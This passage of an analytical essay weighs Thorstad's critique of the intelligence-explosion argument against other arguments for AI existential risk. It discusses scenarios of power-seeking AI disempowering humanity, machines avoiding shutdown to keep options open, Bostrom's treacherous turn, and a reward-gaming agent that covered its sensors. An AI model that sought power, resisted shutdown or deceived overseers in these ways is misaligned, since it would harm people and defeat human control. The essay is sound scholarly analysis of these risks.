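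The obvious reply is that these arguments don't need a singleton. In Carlsmith's fifth premise, power-seeking by AI systems disempowers nearly all of humanity "in aggregate", and either one system or ten thousand could do that. Bales and colleagues call power gained through sheer numbers "supernumerosity", but add the condition that the systems cooperate. If half of them work to keep people in charge, we can't tell from the numbers who would win.

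The chance that most AI systems have bad goals depends heavily on how similar the systems are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are ten equally powerful systems, each with a 10 percent chance of having bad goals. If those chances are independent, the probability that most of the ten have bad goals is about one in 7,000. If all ten are copies of the same model, it is 10 percent, because either all of them have bad goals or none do. The real situation may be close to the second case. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi 2025), a paper that dismisses existential risk, reports that four firms control 90 percent of computing power.

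A leader could still emerge without the most extreme kind of growth. Ord describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Such growth could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one.

Thorstad is right that defenders of the later arguments have to explain why many systems would fail together or cooperate against people, which Bostrom didn't need to explain. They have some plausible answers, so this is a reason to be less confident in the later arguments, but it doesn't refute them.

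### Are ordinary powers enough?

The objection about power is stronger. Thorstad observes that Carlsmith replaces Bostrom's superpowers with more mundane ones, such as hacking, money, coordination, social influence and access to weapons. He thinks showing that these could lead to an existential catastrophe would take a much longer and more detailed argument. In a footnote, he complains that Carlsmith doesn't argue extensively that these powers would let machines permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

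He compares this with nuclear war. People increasingly agree, he writes, that even if somebody used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone, the result would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Showing that machines might cause financial disasters, manipulate people or misfire weapons is therefore not enough to show that they pose an existential risk.

Carlsmith's report contains a partial answer. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't spread on purpose. A machine that seeks power would keep working against the people trying to contain it. Survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild, but machines that had won a conflict could prevent the losers from doing so. Carlsmith's catastrophe also requires only that people lose power permanently, which may be easier to bring about than killing the whole human race.

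That explains why losing to machines might be worse than an ordinary disaster, but not why people would lose. Carlsmith gives only about two pages to how machines might gain power. He also warns against assuming that the more intelligent species always wins control. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. He originally put the chance that serious damage would lead to disempowerment at only 40 percent, which reflects some of this doubt.

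A common objection to making the explosion central is that a machine can be dangerous without improving itself. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* expects AI to be able to take over the world before it can build a more powerful AI that perfectly shares its values. The general objection is correct, since neither the orthogonality thesis nor instrumental convergence depends on how a machine became capable.

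But this doesn't remove Thorstad's difficulty, which is about how much a machine can do, not who designed it. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* agrees that self-improvement is only one of many paths to catastrophe, and compares the dangers of AI short of superintelligence with nuclear war and pandemics. Those would be terrible, but nuclear war is Thorstad's example of a disaster that humanity would probably survive.

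Thorstad's reasoning also has a gap. Even without acceleration, steady growth could eventually give machines the powers Bostrom described, although people would have decades to prepare.

### Is there still a reason to act now?

The third difficulty is that a distant threat gives us less reason to act today. Thorstad points out that safety methods for current systems may be useless for the systems that turn out to be dangerous, just as methods designed for logic-based expert systems might be useless for deep learning. Later generations will also know more and have more money. If all goes well, they will have fewer urgent problems, such as extreme poverty, to spend it on.

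This is sensible advice about a threat a century away. But most of the later arguments require only AI of roughly human ability, at least in some fields. The survey Thorstad cites implies a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2056. Bales and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that gives a 50% chance of superhuman general-purpose AI by 2047, and a forecasting site whose January 2024 forecast for human-level AI was 2032.

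By late 2026 the threat looks closer still. AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, and the best models can finish software tasks that take skilled people two working days. Even if Jack Clark's forecast of an AI that builds its own successor by the end of 2028 is several years too early, there would be no later generation to leave the problem to. The comparison with expert systems is also weaker now. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks, as they were when Thorstad wrote, so safety research on them has a fair chance of applying to what developers build in the next few years.

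The point about urgency is therefore weak against arguments that depend only on human-level AI, but stronger against those that depend on superintelligence. Without an explosion, people may have decades to study human-level machines before far more capable ones exist, and some of today's work could wait until there are human-level machines to study.

Thorstad told Into AI Safety in an interview that some people say they don't need the singularity hypothesis to worry about extinction. But they also want to say that preventing extinction is far more important than, for instance, fighting poverty, because of all the people who could live in the future. He argues that this second claim requires the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk of extinction is perhaps 10 or 20 percent this century, then falls by four or five orders of magnitude and stays there for about a billion years.

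A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 10 percent in every century, forever. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + ... = 9

Removing all of this century's risk raises the total to 10 centuries, a gain of one. If the risk instead falls to one in a million per century after this one, removing this century's 10 percent risk gains about 100,000 centuries.

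According to Thorstad, the most popular reason to expect such a fall is what he calls a singularity story, in which AI becomes so intelligent, so quickly, that it manages all the other risks for us. Someone who stops believing in the intelligence explosion may lose part of the reason for ranking AI above every other problem. But a superintelligence that took fifty years to build might offer the same protection. And a person who cares mainly about people alive now doesn't need the hypothesis, since a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is bad enough.

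### Would machines seek that much power?

Thorstad has also criticised the later arguments directly. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he separates three claims:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

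Thorstad calls the last claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and argues that the case for power-seeking depends on it. The first claim is much easier to defend, but it doesn't imply the last. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

Defenders of the argument often cite training failures as evidence that machines might lack such scruples. One simulated agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give every living person a tumour to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

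The answer shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do after long training to get results, since a system can state a rule correctly and still break it. Even so, a bucket over the head is far less serious than the disempowerment of humanity, and defenders of the case for AI risk need to explain why small failures would grow into enormous ones.

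Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to prove a more general result. Suppose, as a simple case, that switching a machine off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose among three others. If we assign four different rewards to the four outcomes at random, shutdown gets the highest reward only a quarter of the time, so on most assignments the machine does better by staying on. They prove a much more general version, and conjecture that machines of this kind would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

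Thorstad replies by imagining Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a machine can enter but never leave. If Dreamland contains enough states, the theorem implies that most assignments of reward favour going there. Designers could then make a dangerous machine harmless by telling it about Dreamland. Perhaps a clever machine would disregard the number of states in Dreamland, because one way of counting sheep is much like another. But then we can't predict what it will do by counting its options. Thorstad adds that people train machines in environments they have chosen, so a machine is more likely to end up with some sets of values than others.

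These are good reasons not to treat the theorem as a forecast. But Thorstad may be demanding too much of Carlsmith, whose fourth premise is that *some* of the systems people deploy will seek power on a large scale. Thorstad looks for proof that a wide range of intelligent agents would. If thousands of such systems are in use, a small share with bad goals might be enough, provided the others don't stop them.

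This criticism doesn't depend on growth, and it may matter more than the criticism of the explosion. Only a few arguments assume fast growth, but nearly every argument for an AI takeover includes a claim about the machines' goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes power-seeking and the singularity hypothesis as the two leading arguments for existential risk, but the singularity hypothesis is an argument for risk only when combined with a claim about goals.

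The same paper lists *Against the singularity hypothesis* as a possible challenge to Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build sufficiently powerful systems by 2070. But that premise only requires AI to outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, so doubts about whether intelligence can grow orders of magnitude beyond the human level have little bearing on it.

### How much would the risk fall?

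Let p be the probability of an intelligence explosion, a the probability of catastrophe if there is one, and b the probability of catastrophe if there isn't. Then

total risk = p · a + (1 − p) · b

The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula. They assume that a is 50 percent and that a critic persuades someone to lower p from 10 percent to 1 percent.

| Chance of catastrophe without an explosion (b) | Total risk when p is 10% | Total risk when p is 1% |
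|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.5% | 5.5% | 1.0% |

The critic removes 4 to 4.5 percentage points of risk in both rows, which is less than half of the total in the upper row and more than four-fifths in the lower row. A stronger case against an explosion can't bring the total below b unless b changes.

Two people can therefore agree with everything Thorstad says about growth and still disagree about how much it matters, because they assign different values to b. His points about competition and ordinary powers are reasons to think b is small. Carlsmith's estimates of 5 percent and later more than 10 percent can't settle the value of b, because they cover every way his six premises might come true, including ways that involve an explosion.

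The two quantities may also move together. If AI progress stalled completely, both an explosion and the slower routes to catastrophe would become less likely. But evidence that intelligence can't keep accelerating far above the human level would lower p while leaving b almost unchanged, and most of Thorstad's evidence is of this kind.

### Did the critics choose the wrong target?

The charge that critics attack an argument the case for AI risk doesn't need fits El Louadi fairly well. El Louadi calls the intelligence explosion the "foundational premise" of the existential-risk thesis, and writes that both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book rest on a chain from explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. But the AI in the book's main story avoids making itself smarter, at least at first, and still gains power.

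El Louadi's evidence against an explosion is also weak. Annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

El Louadi also attacks the rest of the chain, arguing that current models defer too much to their users and that engineers have made catastrophic failures much rarer. Those points would count against the later arguments too. But they concern systems too weak to take over, and in Bostrom's treacherous turn, an AI behaves well at that stage.

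The charge is mostly unfair to Thorstad. Bostrom, an AI risk researcher, did use fast growth as a premise in a case for catastrophe, and Thorstad answers Bostrom's evidence for it at length, so he isn't mistaking a forecast about superintelligence for an argument about danger. He also acknowledges other arguments. He told Into AI Safety that a common response to his paper was sympathy from people who had come to think that other arguments were improving and had better data.

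The charge is fairer in two respects. Thorstad puts Yudkowsky's name on the argument and cites *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, but he doesn't examine its case for rapid growth, so he leaves its evidence from human evolution unanswered. The paper also gives only about two pages to the later arguments, some of which had been in print for years. It names three difficulties with them but doesn't have room to show that the arguments fail because of them. His 2026 paper on power-seeking does much more to address those arguments, without relying on any claim about how fast intelligence can grow.
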